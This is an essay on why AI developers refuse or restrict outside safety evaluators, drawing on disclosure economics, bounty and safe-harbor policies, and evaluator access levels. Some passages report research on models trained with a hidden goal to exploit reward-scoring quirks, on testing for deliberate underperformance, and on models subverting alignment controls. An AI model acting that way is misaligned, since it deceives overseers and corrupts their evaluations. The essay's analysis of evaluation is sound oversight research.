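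The security argument for going first has some merit, because a model that finds software flaws can help defenders fix them before attackers learn of them. But the policy could also reduce testing. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called Anthropic's decision a "worrying precedent" and said that AISI has more capacity than its American counterpart, CAISI. The public might also learn less. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites Wall Street Journal reporting that officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing its reports.

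On October 11 The Telegraph reported that the White House had dropped the request after lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. The restored access covers unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind (Butcher, 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*). Narayan confirmed the news the next day and was "very confident" that Britain could test the latest models (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). But he also warned that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

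### Why the refusal says little about motives

A refusal is evidence of a company's motives only if a company with different motives would have been less likely to refuse. Suppose that, without political pressure, a company afraid of the findings would refuse AISI 60% of the time, and an unafraid company 10% of the time. Someone who initially thought the two equally likely should, after a refusal, put the chance that the company is afraid at 86%. Now suppose the White House asks the company to refuse, and the refusal rates rise to 98% and 95%. A refusal should then raise that person's estimate only from 50% to 51%.

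Such high figures are plausible even though the White House made a request, not a formal order. In June the government had used export controls to cut off foreign users of Mythos 5 and Fable 5. That month it also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to partners the government approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first request of its kind before a launch. Officials called cooperation voluntary, but The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* reports that the government would need to approve the companies' lists of partners for their restricted cyber models. A company in that position would probably defy Washington over British testing only if it valued the testing very highly.

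The order of events leaves some doubt about why Anthropic restricted Mythos 5.1. Butcher writes that the White House's instruction prompted the restriction, so the instruction would have come before September 1. Yet AISI tested GPT-6 Astra at about the same time. American officials may already have finished with Astra, or they may not have asked OpenAI yet. If Anthropic made its decision before anyone asked, the decision is better evidence of its own motives. Anthropic may also have welcomed a request that spared it another round of British tests, but outsiders couldn't distinguish that from reluctant compliance.

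## What silence reveals, and what each explanation predicts

The White House's request made it hard to infer Anthropic's motives from its refusal to let British testers in. Usually no government has made such a request, and outsiders have to decide what to conclude when a company turns evaluators away or doesn't publish their findings. Economists have studied a general version of this problem since the early 1980s, asking what buyers should conclude when a seller says nothing about a product's quality.

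### Why silence should look like bad news

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a seller whose boxes could each hold from zero to 100 apples. The seller knows how many are in each box and can label it with the exact number, label it with a vaguer claim or leave it unlabeled, but can't lie, because buyers will count the apples later. If the seller promises at least six apples, buyers should expect exactly six, since a seller with seven would have promised seven. If there is no label, they should expect an empty box. Any seller with at least one apple therefore does better by labeling the box.

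The same reasoning works for safety. Suppose each company's safety score lies between 0 and 1, with every score equally likely, and customers value a company at the score they expect it to have. If every company below 0.5 kept quiet, customers would expect a quiet company to score 0.25, the average for that group. A company with a score of 0.4 would then gain by publishing. Once all the companies above 0.25 had published, customers would expect only 0.125 from the rest, and more companies would publish. Economists call this process unraveling, and it continues until only the worst company hasn't published.

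Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who chooses which facts to tell a buyer. The buyer's best policy is "extreme skepticism", which means assuming that any fact the salesman hides is very unfavorable, and the salesman's best response is to hide nothing.

AI companies don't fit these models. If they did, the public could assume the worst about any company that shut evaluators out, and companies would compete to let them in. Grossman's sellers can prove what they say, but a developer that calls its model safe is in much the same position as a doctor who can't prove to a patient that he is the best ulcer specialist in the world. Independent evaluators can supply some of the proof. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) suggests that a firm could make its test results credible by having a reputable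 independent body attest to them. A company with good results therefore loses some of the proof it could have had when it refuses evaluators.

Companies may also leave out results because readers have limited time. Milgrom shows that if a buyer can take in only a few facts, the salesman reports the most favorable ones, and a sensible buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one reported. A company that runs 40 safety tests and features its best ten in a system card may be doing the same thing, even if it has no trade secrets to protect or lawsuits to fear.

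### Silence when publishing is costly

In 1983 Robert Verrecchia added a fixed cost of disclosure to the argument and found that unraveling then stops partway. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* gives a simplified version. A company that publishes a score of x ends up with x − c, where c is the cost of disclosure, while a silent company gets the average score of all the silent companies.

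Let T be the score that divides the companies that publish from those that don't. The silent companies' scores are spread evenly between 0 and T, so their average is T/2. A company that scores exactly T must do equally well either way, which means that

T − c = T/2, and so T = 2c.

If publishing costs 0.1, the 20% of companies with scores below 0.2 stay silent. If it costs 0.3, the silent share rises to 60% and includes companies with above-average scores, between 0.5 and 0.6. At a cost of 0.5 or more, no company publishes.

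Silent companies still have worse results on average in this model. When publishing lowers a company's payoff by 0.3, the silent companies have an average score of 0.3, because those with the best results publish anyway. So even if outsiders believe a company that cites trade secrets, they should expect its results to be somewhat worse than average.

This conclusion depends on the cost being the same for every company, but a developer may lose the most by revealing its best technique. Smith describes later models in which good news about a company also encourages its competitors, which gives the company a reason to withhold it. In a 1990 model by Alfred Wagenhofer, good news makes others more likely to act against the company, and the company may publish only middling results. An AI developer might likewise withhold news of its greatest success.

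*Discretionary Disclosure* (Richarson, 2001) describes a later finding of Verrecchia's that companies publish more readily when their information is more precise, because withholding precise information hurts them more. The weak harnesses and contaminated test questions that OpenAI complains about make test results less precise, and therefore make it easier for a company to stay silent.

Companies that face a disclosure cost would also prefer that nobody published. With a cost of 0.3, publishing improves customers' opinion of some companies and worsens it for others, but the average opinion stays at 0.5. The 40% that publish each pay 0.3, which is an average loss of 0.12 across all companies. If the industry agreed to publish nothing, it would save this money even if every company had excellent results, but the public would lose the information.

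### Silence when nobody knows whether there are results

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asks why managers withhold information even when releasing it wouldn't affect the company's future earnings. One answer is that a company without results can't prove that it has none, so outsiders can't distinguish it from a company that is withholding bad results.

Suppose each company has evidence with probability 0.5, publishing is free, and T is now the score below which companies hide what they know. Out of 100 companies, 50 have no evidence, and their average score is 0.5. The other 50 have evidence, and 50T of them hide it, with an average score of T/2. The average for all silent companies is therefore

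(50 × 0.5 + 50T × T/2) / (50 + 50T).

A company with evidence that it scores exactly T must again do equally well by disclosing or staying silent, so this average must equal T. Multiplying out gives T² + 2T − 1 = 0, so T is √2 − 1, or about 0.41. More generally, if p is the probability that a company has no evidence, then T = √p / (1 + √p). When 90% of companies have evidence, p is 0.1 and the threshold falls to about 0.24.

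Silence becomes more suspicious as testing becomes more common. If half of 100 companies have evidence, about 71 are silent, but only 21 of those are hiding a bad result. If 90 have evidence, about 32 are silent, and 22 of those are hiding a bad result. The chance that a silent company is hiding a bad result therefore rises from 29% to 68%.

Dye's threshold is always below the average score, so companies in this model never hide a better-than-average result, but a company that faces a disclosure cost might hide one. If leaked documents showed that a silent AI company had excellent results, a wish to protect secrets would explain its silence better than fear of the findings.

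Outsiders often can't tell what evidence an AI company has. Participants could leave METR's early 2026 pilot without anyone disclosing it. Similarly, credit-rating agencies' contracts let a firm keep secret both a rating and the fact that it bought one, according to research cited in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* (Bar-Gill and Porat, 2017). In December 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* reported that none of the 12 developers it assessed had committed to letting external evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression. When no report appeared, the public couldn't know whether the model was untested or an evaluator had tested it but couldn't publish.

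*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* discusses a compromise in which a company announces that a review has taken place but not what it found. The paper objects that this tells outsiders nothing about the findings. Going by Dye's model, outsiders would learn a little, because the announcement confirms that the company has results, and a company with good results would usually want to publish them.

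### How a duty to disclose can discourage testing

A law could make companies publish whatever they find, but some might then choose not to test. Take the example where half the companies have evidence, and suppose a company gets evidence by paying for a test. Without the law, customers value an untested company at 0.41, because they can't distinguish it from one that is hiding a bad score. A company that tests can publish any score above 0.41 and hide any score below it. Customers then value it at 0.59 on average, so it would pay up to 0.17 for the test.

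Now suppose the law requires companies to publish every result, and everyone obeys. Customers know that a silent company hasn't tested, so they value it at 0.5. A company that tests is valued at its true score, which also averages 0.5, so it expects to gain nothing from the test and won't pay for it. The example leaves out other reasons to test, such as finding flaws in time to fix them, but it shows how much of a test's value to a company can come from the option to hide the result.

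Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, describe the effect as a paradox: "only if disclosure is mandatory will a seller not test and disclose". Testing is free in their model, so when disclosure is voluntary, customers can assume that a silent seller has tested and is hiding the result. Mandatory disclosure makes it believable that a silent seller hasn't tested.

Less testing can be better for society. *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (Shavell, 1994) finds that sellers who may stay silent test more than is good for society, and favors requiring them to disclose what they learn. Part of what they gain from a test is the chance to hide a bad result at the buyer's expense, which benefits nobody else. Polinsky and Shavell later showed that the extra testing can be worthwhile, because more good news comes out. They found the same tradeoff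 when firms are liable for negligence. It disappears under strict liability, where a firm pays for the harm its product causes however careful it was, because customers who expect full compensation needn't worry about the risk. Customers couldn't count on full compensation after a catastrophe caused by AI, since no company could compensate everyone.

Shavell assumes that buyer and seller know equally little before the test, which is rarely true of an AI developer and its customers. Bar-Gill and Porat consider a homeowner who has lived in a house for ten years and suspects there is water under the foundations. If the owner has to show buyers any surveyor's report, the owner may not hire a surveyor, so that buyers assume the house is average. Owners of sound houses may pay for unnecessary surveys to set their houses apart. A duty to disclose can therefore discourage testing by the sellers with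 the most reason to test. A developer whose staff already suspect that its chatbot manipulates lonely users is in the same position as the homeowner who suspects water under the foundations.

The government could solve this problem by requiring companies to run the tests as well as publish the results, but regulators would have to know which tests to require. Polinsky and Shavell cite American rules that required bicycle manufacturers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider, but not to test them for a heavier rider or to test how long the brake cables last. A law that listed today's AI tests would probably have similar gaps.

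Penalties for hiding results can backfire too. In a later article, *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure*, Dye finds that higher damages can make a seller disclose less often. If the damages go to the buyer, a buyer who expects compensation for hidden defects will pay more to a silent seller, which gives the seller a reason to stay silent. Broad disclosure laws can also produce too much information. Grossman argues that sellers who expect lawsuits disclose so much information, including irrelevant details, that buyers can no longer tell good products from bad ones. The 94 pages of risk warnings in Anthropic's stock market filing may partly reflect this.

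### Whether people do assume the worst

Unraveling depends on the audience being suspicious of silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News*, tested this with a laboratory game in which senders chose whether to reveal what they knew to receivers. Senders revealed good news and withheld bad news, and were right on average about how receivers would react. Many receivers weren't suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. In an earlier version of the study, receivers interpreted silence more accurately after learning how often senders disclosed at each level of quality.

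Companies can stay silent even when publishing is free if customers trust them too much. Suppose customers believe that silent companies have an average score of 0.3. Every company below 0.3 then stays silent, and the true average of these companies is 0.15, half of what customers believe. Customers would correct this mistake if they regularly learned the hidden scores, but the public seldom finds out what an AI company chose not to publish. A bank or an insurer choosing an AI supplier may be more suspicious than the players in a laboratory game, and it can refuse to sign a contract until it sees the results.

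### The same silence from different causes

In these models, a company that fears consequences is hiding a bad result, while trade secrets and misuse risk act as disclosure costs. Either explanation can produce the same amount of silence. If every company has results and publishing costs 0.3, 60% stay silent. If publishing costs nothing but only 64% of companies have results, 60% also stay silent, because out of every 100 companies, 36 have nothing to publish and 24 hide scores below 0.375. Counting the silent companies wouldn't distinguish these two industries, but the table shows that they respond differently when one factor changes.

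| Change | Share silent where publishing is costly | Share silent where outsiders don't know who has results |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 60% |
| The cost of publishing falls by 0.2 | 20% | 60% |
| Everyone learns that every company has results | 60% | Almost none |

In the right-hand column, publishing is already free, so lowering its cost changes nothing. In the middle column, everyone already knew all the companies had results.

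The models don't fit real motives perfectly. Customers can leave a company on suspicion alone, but a court needs evidence, so a company may gain from withholding a bad report even after everyone has guessed what it says. Fear of lawsuits can therefore keep it silent when Dye's model predicts it would publish. Misuse risk falls mostly on other people, so it affects the company's decision only if the company cares about them or expects to be held responsible.

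The motives can also coincide. Publishing a finding that a model gives a novice a lot of help with a pathogen would embarrass the company and help criminals, and it may show competitors how capable the model is. Silence about the finding therefore fits all three explanations. Cases where only one motive applies are much better evidence of why a company stays silent.

### Four ways to tell the explanations apart

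A company worried about lawsuits has a strong reason to prevent tests of a product already on sale, even on low-danger subjects such as how a chatbot treats people in distress. If its worry were misuse or trade secrets, it would have little reason to prevent those tests.

A company can also let evaluators work on its own secured computers, where they can't easily copy anything and staff can monitor what the model does. This makes leaks and accidents less likely but doesn't make a bad finding any less damaging to the company. If secrets or misuse are the real concern, the company should accept such an arrangement and perhaps help pay for it. If the company also decides what the evaluators publish, its acceptance is weaker evidence that it doesn't fear the consequences of a bad finding.

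If a company edits a report to protect its secrets, we should expect it to remove technical details, flattering or not, and leave the conclusions alone. The standard rating system that *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests would help test a company's motive, since a rating need not reveal much about how the company trained its model. A company guarding only its methods should be willing to publish even a low rating, while one afraid of bad publicity would want to publish only a high one.

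A change in the law can affect one motive for refusing evaluation without affecting the others. If a law stopped plaintiffs from using evaluators' reports in court, companies afraid of lawsuits should become more open, while those guarding secrets should barely react. A law that made companies pay for harm would worry those that expect their products to fail, but trade secrets would be as safe as before. Grossman's work on warranties supports this, because a seller who can't easily prove a product's quality can still promise to pay if it breaks. An AI company that refuses evaluators but willingly accepts liability is therefore probably not hiding bad results, at least about the kinds of harm it could afford to pay for.

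Companies can have several motives at once, and a company that has already tested a model privately can freely offer access where it knows the results are good. An offer of access is better evidence of openness when the company makes it before anyone knows what the evaluators will find. With these limits, the table shows what behavior to expect from a company if one motive outweighs the others.

| Main reason | Low-danger subjects | Offers of secure access | Control of publication | Changes in the law |
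|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of consequences | Restricts tests, especially where customers could sue | Stays reluctant unless it controls what evaluators publish | Tries to soften or block bad findings, but publishes good ones | Opens up if the law keeps reports out of court; resists a duty to publish, and may test less under one |
| Trade secrets | Allows tests of the public product | Accepts if evaluators keep what they learn confidential | Removes technical details, flattering or not, and leaves conclusions alone | Opens up if the law punishes leaks or makes every competitor disclose the same things |
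| Misuse risk | Allows tests | Accepts if security and monitoring are good | Removes dangerous details and delays publication until it fixes the flaw | Opens up if the law screens evaluators and sets security rules; protection from lawsuits changes little |
| Practical and political reasons | Allows tests that need no help from staff | Accepts if the work is manageable and no government objects | Wants time to correct errors, but accepts criticism | Cooperates once the law sets clear standards or officials withdraw their objections |

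## Whether restrictions are tightest where the danger is greatest

A company that restricts outside testing mainly to prevent misuse should be strictest about tests involving biological weapons and hacking. It should have little objection to outsiders testing its public products for bias, leaks of personal information or copying of protected works. Child safety is a mixed case because most tests of how a chatbot talks to teenagers are harmless, but a test of an image generator could produce illegal pictures.

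### Account bans and the research they discourage

In 2024 Longpre and colleagues found that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Inflection and Midjourney all barred users from jailbreaking their models, which means using prompts that get past the safeguards. The bans applied regardless of how dangerous the subject was, so a researcher who got a model to write hate speech broke the same rule as one who got it to explain how to grow a pathogen. The company could close either account without giving a reason.

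"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" reports that, to its authors' knowledge, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had each suspended accounts during public-interest research. The paper withholds most of the details to protect the researchers' anonymity, so readers can't tell whether the suspended researchers were testing dangerous or harmless subjects.

The one case the paper describes concerns copyright. Reid Southen, an artist who co-wrote it, had shown with Gary Marcus that the image generator Midjourney would reproduce protected works. Midjourney repeatedly suspended Southen's account without warning. It also changed its terms to say that if users knowingly infringed and cost it money, it would "come find You and collect that money from You". Southen's findings wouldn't help anyone build a weapon, so fear of lawsuits explains Midjourney's behavior much better than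 fear of misuse does. But the clause applies to any customer who infringes, and Midjourney isn't a frontier developer, so the case is weak evidence about OpenAI or Anthropic.

The threat of a ban also affects research that never leads to a suspension. Longpre and colleagues describe researchers who waited for someone else to go first, chose tamer attacks, or shared their findings only with close contacts. Many preferred Meta's Llama models because they could run them on their own computers, without an account that could be banned. These impressions come from informal conversations among the authors and their colleagues. They leave out anyone who gave up before starting, so they could understate the problem as easily as exaggerate it. Longpre and colleagues also say that OpenAI often enforced its rules loosely.

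### Legal and technical safe harbors

Stanford HAI reports that more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in March 2024 calling for a safe harbor. Eight months earlier, many AI companies had promised the White House to "incent third-party discovery and reporting of issues and vulnerabilities".

Longpre and colleagues want two protections. One is a legal safe harbor, in which a company promises not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow its disclosure rules. American companies could most obviously sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers unauthorized access to computers, or section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which covers getting around technical locks on copyrighted material. A company can give up its own claims under these laws, but it can't protect anyone from criminal prosecution.

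A technical safe harbor, which protects the researcher's account, is harder to provide because researchers and criminals may send the same prompts. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or nonprofits could vouch for researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse. Alternatively, the company could suspend suspicious accounts as it does now and let an independent reviewer hear appeals.

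Under the proposal, researchers would have to report flaws promptly and usually keep them confidential for 90 days. They would lose their protection if they broke the law or harmed anyone. A company worried about misuse would want much the same conditions, so its response to the proposal helps show whether misuse is its main concern. In 2024 Meta and Anthropic protected only traditional security research, and both reserved "final and sole discretion" over who was acting in good faith. Either company could therefore withdraw its protection after seeing the results, so researchers could hardly rely on it.

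*Frontier AI Auditing* points out that even without a new law, developers could offer similar protection by contract now, including a promise not to retaliate against people who find flaws.

### What the companies have changed

OpenAI acted first, extending its legal protection to "academic model safety research" after reading a draft of the 2024 paper, though the authors thought the scope was still unclear. In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) opened a public bounty program for safety flaws, such as hidden text that hijacks an AI agent and makes it leak a user's data. The program excludes jailbreaks, although OpenAI may reward a flaw that leads directly to harm and has a clear fix. It also covers answers that reveal proprietary information about the model's reasoning, which concerns trade secrets more than safety.

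OpenAI pays researchers for jailbreaks in biology. In July, OpenAI (2026) made this bounty permanent and doubled the top reward to $50,000 for a universal jailbreak, one that works across many harmful questions. Researchers must apply, and those OpenAI accepts sign a non-disclosure agreement.

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* offers up to $35,000 for a universal jailbreak on biological threats and gives participants free access to a model. Participants cannot disclose a jailbreak without Anthropic's consent, even after Anthropic has fixed it. The risk of misuse partly justifies this secrecy, since an old jailbreak may still work on another company's model. Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish ordinary security flaws and asks only to coordinate the timing, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. Anthropic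 is therefore more secretive about biological jailbreaks than about ordinary security flaws, as the misuse explanation predicts.

Anthropic's rules for everyone else fit this pattern less well. Its *Usage Policy* forbids bypassing the safeguards on any subject "without prior authorization from Anthropic". Permission is easiest to find in the dangerous fields, because people working in cybersecurity and the life sciences can apply for versions with adjusted safeguards.

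Anthropic also gives researchers free usage, normally worth $1,000, for safety topics it considers a high priority. But Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* says these researchers must still follow the usage policy. Someone studying jailbreaks can apply to the bounty program, or ask for an exemption through an Anthropic employee they already work closely with. A researcher who knows nobody at the company and wants to test whether users can trick Claude into racist abuse has no obvious way to get permission.

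That researcher could at least appeal a ban. In 2024 Longpre and colleagues found no evidence of an appeals process at Anthropic, but the company now publishes figures on appeals. Between January and June 2026, Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, about 11% of those appealed. The company doesn't count researchers separately, and most of the banned accounts probably had nothing to do with research.

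Google's AI bounty program of October 2025 excludes jailbreaks and alignment issues, though Google encourages people to report them in other ways, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. Google has taken copyright reports through a separate channel, with no bounty, since at least 2023 (Google, 2023). The social network X, where many people use xAI's chatbot Grok, banned jailbreaking in new terms that took effect on January 15, 2026 (PiunikaWeb, 2025).

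*Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compared the rules of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI as of November 2025. All five banned abuse of the platform, which often included getting around safeguards, but only Anthropic and OpenAI had a specific rule against developing weapons. This looks odd if the rules are mainly meant to prevent misuse, although all five also banned illegal activity, which would cover most weapons development.

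Davidson and colleagues found obstacles to harmless social science too. Anthropic bars most systems that infer people's emotions, and OpenAI bars classifying people by their social behavior or personal traits. Presumably these rules are aimed at surveillance and restrict researchers by accident. They mostly affect researchers who use a model as a tool, rather than those who test the model itself.

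Companies can now adopt a ready-made legal safe harbor, HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*. Those that do exempt good-faith research from conflicting terms of service, promise not to sue, and agree to confirm a researcher's good faith if someone else sues. They don't explicitly promise to keep the researcher's account open. HackerOne already runs Anthropic's bounty program, so adopting the statement should take Anthropic little work. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI answered CyberScoop's request for comment.

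### Where to report a flaw

A researcher who finds a flaw also has to work out whom to tell. *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough* (Longpre, 2025) describes three common responses: people keep quiet, email one company, or post on social media before someone else does. It proposes a coordinated flaw disclosure system like the one for ordinary software, in which researchers would fill in a standard report that could go to every affected company. Those who found problems would receive legal protection and financial rewards.

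In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a reporting form after surveying 12 existing systems. The forms in those systems had between seven and 53 fields, and only three systems let people report anonymously. The bounty forms at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI accept reports of vulnerabilities in the company's own systems, and OpenAI has a separate form for harmful content. Independent databases such as the AI Incident Database accept reports of a much wider range of problems with any company's model. Someone who finds racial bias can report it, but often not through a channel that pays.

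Child safety is especially difficult because possessing the evidence can be a crime. Only one of the 12 systems, the AI Incident Database, gave reporters any guidance about this.

Staff from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were among the 49 experts who advised on the new form, so some people at these companies evidently want to hear about a wider range of flaws. But a company can still ban the person who fills it in.

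### How companies report on bias, privacy and other social effects

In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) studied how much developers and outsiders publish about seven subjects where misuse is rarely the main worry: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups, privacy, environmental impact, financial cost, and the labor of the people who label data and moderate content. The paper's ICML 2026 version covers 186 reports that developers released with their models and 248 outside sources.

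The researchers scored each report from 0 to 3 on each subject. A report got 0 for leaving the subject out, 1 for a vague statement such as "we check for bias", 2 for a concrete result with little explanation of the method, and 3 for enough detail to understand the test. In the 2025 version, the developers' reports averaged 0.72 and the outside evaluations averaged 2.62.

This gap exaggerates the difference in quality. Outside studies entered the sample because they examined one of the seven subjects, while a company's report scored zero for every subject it omitted. A company that scored 3 on two subjects and omitted the other five would average about 0.86, while an outside study that scored 3 on its only subject would average 3. Changes within companies are more informative. Meta's score on bias fell from 3 for Llama 2 to 1 for Llama 4.

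In interviews, one developer said of bias that, in the current political climate, "it's something we downplay". Another said that on the environment "companies don't want to make themselves look bad, so they just don't report anything". This is unusually direct evidence of fear, although it comes from a few anonymous people and concerns companies' own reporting, not outsiders' access. The first developer also said that companies often run evaluations only when these help sell the product, affect business metrics or satisfy a regulator, which sounds more like indifference than fear.

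Outsiders have done a good deal of bias testing without permission. Reuel and colleagues counted 103 outside evaluations of bias in OpenAI's models and 29 in Anthropic's. Many such tests need no jailbreak, since a researcher can send a chatbot the same résumé under different names and compare the answers. But outsiders can't work out how many people labeled a company's training data or what they earned. The risk of misuse can't explain why only 12% of the developers' reports addressed this kind of labor at all.

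### The fields where companies invite outsiders

Companies usually ask the outside evaluators they invite to work on the most dangerous subjects. OpenAI's August 2025 system card for GPT-5 lists violent attack planning, jailbreaks, prompt injection and bioweapons among the priorities for its outside testers. In 2026, AISI tested Mythos Preview's hacking ability, and Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would underperform on purpose. Reuel and colleagues left invited evaluators' reports out of their scores because the reports dealt mainly with fields outside their study, such as biosecurity.

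The table compares what outsiders can do in each field under the programs and rules described above. The last column follows Anthropic's usage policy.

| Subject | Programs for outsiders | Uninvited researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Bounties at Anthropic and OpenAI; adjusted safeguards for approved life scientists at Anthropic; invited evaluators | May not jailbreak |
| Hacking | Adjusted safeguards for approved security workers at Anthropic; invited evaluators | May not jailbreak, or attack systems without the owner's permission |
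| Privacy | OpenAI pays for attacks that make an agent leak a user's data | May ask ordinary questions but not jailbreak |
| Bias | No dedicated bounty | May ask ordinary questions but not jailbreak |
| Child safety | No dedicated bounty | As for bias, but some tests could break the law |
| Copyright | Google accepts reports but pays no bounty | May ask ordinary questions but not jailbreak |

The misuse explanation can account for this, even though it seems to predict the reverse. A company worried about biological weapons has good reason to seek help from biologists it trusts, because it can't fix a weakness it doesn't know about. It would screen them, make them sign confidentiality agreements and keep strangers out, which is roughly what Anthropic and OpenAI do. The misuse explanation accounts less well for the bottom half of the table, where the danger is low but researchers who need a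 jailbreak still have no clear way to get permission.

OpenAI has sought outside help on how ChatGPT responds to people in distress, a subject where misuse is a minor concern. It consulted a network of about 300 physicians and reported in October 2025 that undesired responses had fallen by 39% to 52%. Davidson and colleagues object that outsiders can't examine how OpenAI tested this. OpenAI was already facing the Raine lawsuit when it reported these results, so it had legal reasons both to improve the product and to keep control of the evidence.

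### Explanations other than fear

A company can't safely allow jailbreaks just because the researcher's subject is harmless, since the trick that gets a model to write a racist joke may also get it to explain how to make a poison. This is a good reason for a general rule about jailbreaks. It is less persuasive where a company guards dangerous subjects separately, as Anthropic does with extra filters for biological questions, because a trick that produces racist jokes may fail against those filters. The company could also let researchers look for jailbreaks on condition that they report them privately and wait before publishing, as Longpre and colleagues propose.

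Bounty programs may favor certain subjects because some flaws are easier to judge and fix. OpenAI wants "actionable, discrete remediation steps", and Anthropic can check a biological jailbreak against a fixed set of questions. Bias is rarely as easy to test for or fix. One developer told Reuel and colleagues that some kinds of bias depend so much on context that no evaluations exist for them. This could explain why nobody offers $50,000 for evidence of bias, but it doesn't explain why a researcher who wants no money can't get an exemption.

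Companies may simply be less interested in subjects such as bias. Their safety policies tie decisions about releasing a model to biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks, so companies need evidence about those risks before a launch, while a bad result on bias seldom delays a release.

A company that merely neglects bias would let an uninvited researcher study it at the researcher's own expense, while one that fears the results would try to stop the study. The 103 outside evaluations of bias in OpenAI's models suggest neglect more than fear, at least for tests that need no jailbreak. Midjourney's repeated suspension of Southen suggests fear about copyright, an issue over which copyright owners were already suing AI companies.

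## Whether secure access removes the danger, and whether companies accept it

A company has some reason to ban jailbreaking by strangers, because it doesn't know who they are or what they will do with the results. It has far more control over an evaluator who signs a contract and works on the company's own computers. If evaluators can do their work under those conditions without adding much danger, then misuse risk and trade secrets can't explain why a company still turns them away. Whether they can depends on how much access an evaluation requires, because a model is harder to keep secure when evaluators need to look inside it.

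### What black-box testing misses

In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published an experiment in which they gave a model a hidden goal. They trained it to exploit supposed quirks in the software that scores a model's answers during training. For example, it would add chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong, because it had learned that the software supposedly gave those recipes higher scores. Four teams of researchers then tried to find out what was wrong with the model. Three teams could examine its weights and training data, and all three found the goal. The fourth team could only send it questions and read the answers, and failed to find the goal.

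Four teams are a small sample, and the successful ones had the training data as well as the weights, so we can't tell which helped more. But there are general reasons to expect black-box testers to miss things. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. A tester who can only read answers needs about 30,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If the company also shows the tester the probability the model assigns to each word, the tester can calculate the chance of that exact answer from a single run.

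Answering some questions depends more on the company's records than on access to the model. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) sets out four claims that a developer should be able to make about "subversion", meaning a model's attempts to undermine the methods that align and control it. The claims are that training didn't reward subversion, that strong tests don't bring it out, that the model never attempted it during internal use, and that the company would notice if the model reasoned about it. A black-box tester can properly examine only the second claim. Checking the first requires training records, checking the third requires logs of internal use, and checking the fourth requires the model's raw reasoning and the company's monitoring systems.

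Evaluators who see only the finished model also test too late to detect some dangers. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the behavior behind the Hugging Face incident arose much earlier in development, so no test of the final version could have caught it.

Internal documents can also give evaluators information they could not get by questioning a model, such as how much AI is speeding up a company's research. In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version METR read put the central estimate just below two and added that the company might plausibly have passed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

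### How much access counts as enough

In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed three Access Levels that combine access to the model, information about it and time to test it. Each level includes everything in the one before.

| Level | What evaluators can do with the model | What the company tells them | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Question it, including unfinished and safeguards-off versions, and read its raw reasoning | Its standing instructions, the broad subjects of its training, and how its safeguards work and perform | At least 20 working days |
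| AL2 | Retrain it on their own data, and see word probabilities and the safety filters' responses | Settings for its tools, and detailed methods behind the company's own tests | At least 20 working days |
| AL3 | Inspect and change its internal workings | Detailed contents of the training data, and full reports and transcripts of internal tests | More than 20 working days |

With deeper access, evaluators miss fewer dangerous abilities, and with more time and context they also raise fewer false alarms. But deeper access gives them more information they could leak about the safety filters and the training data.

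A company can partly substitute one kind of access for another. If it wants to keep its training methods private, it can tell evaluators less about them and let evaluators examine the model more closely. If time is short, it can share the model's word probabilities so that evaluators reach firm results with fewer runs. But a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave, is very hard to find without looking inside the model, even with a full description of the training data. And evaluators with three days can't read a thousand pages of documents.

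Charnock and colleagues judged AL2 "clearly within reach" for frontier companies, because existing legal and technical safeguards could handle most of the remaining risk. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had each already offered outsiders some AL2 features. AL3 was more experimental, and no outside evaluator was known to have tried white-box methods, which use full access to a model's internals, on a closed model. But companies gave some evaluators a week or less, at most a quarter of the minimum time for even AL1.

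### Ways to let evaluators in

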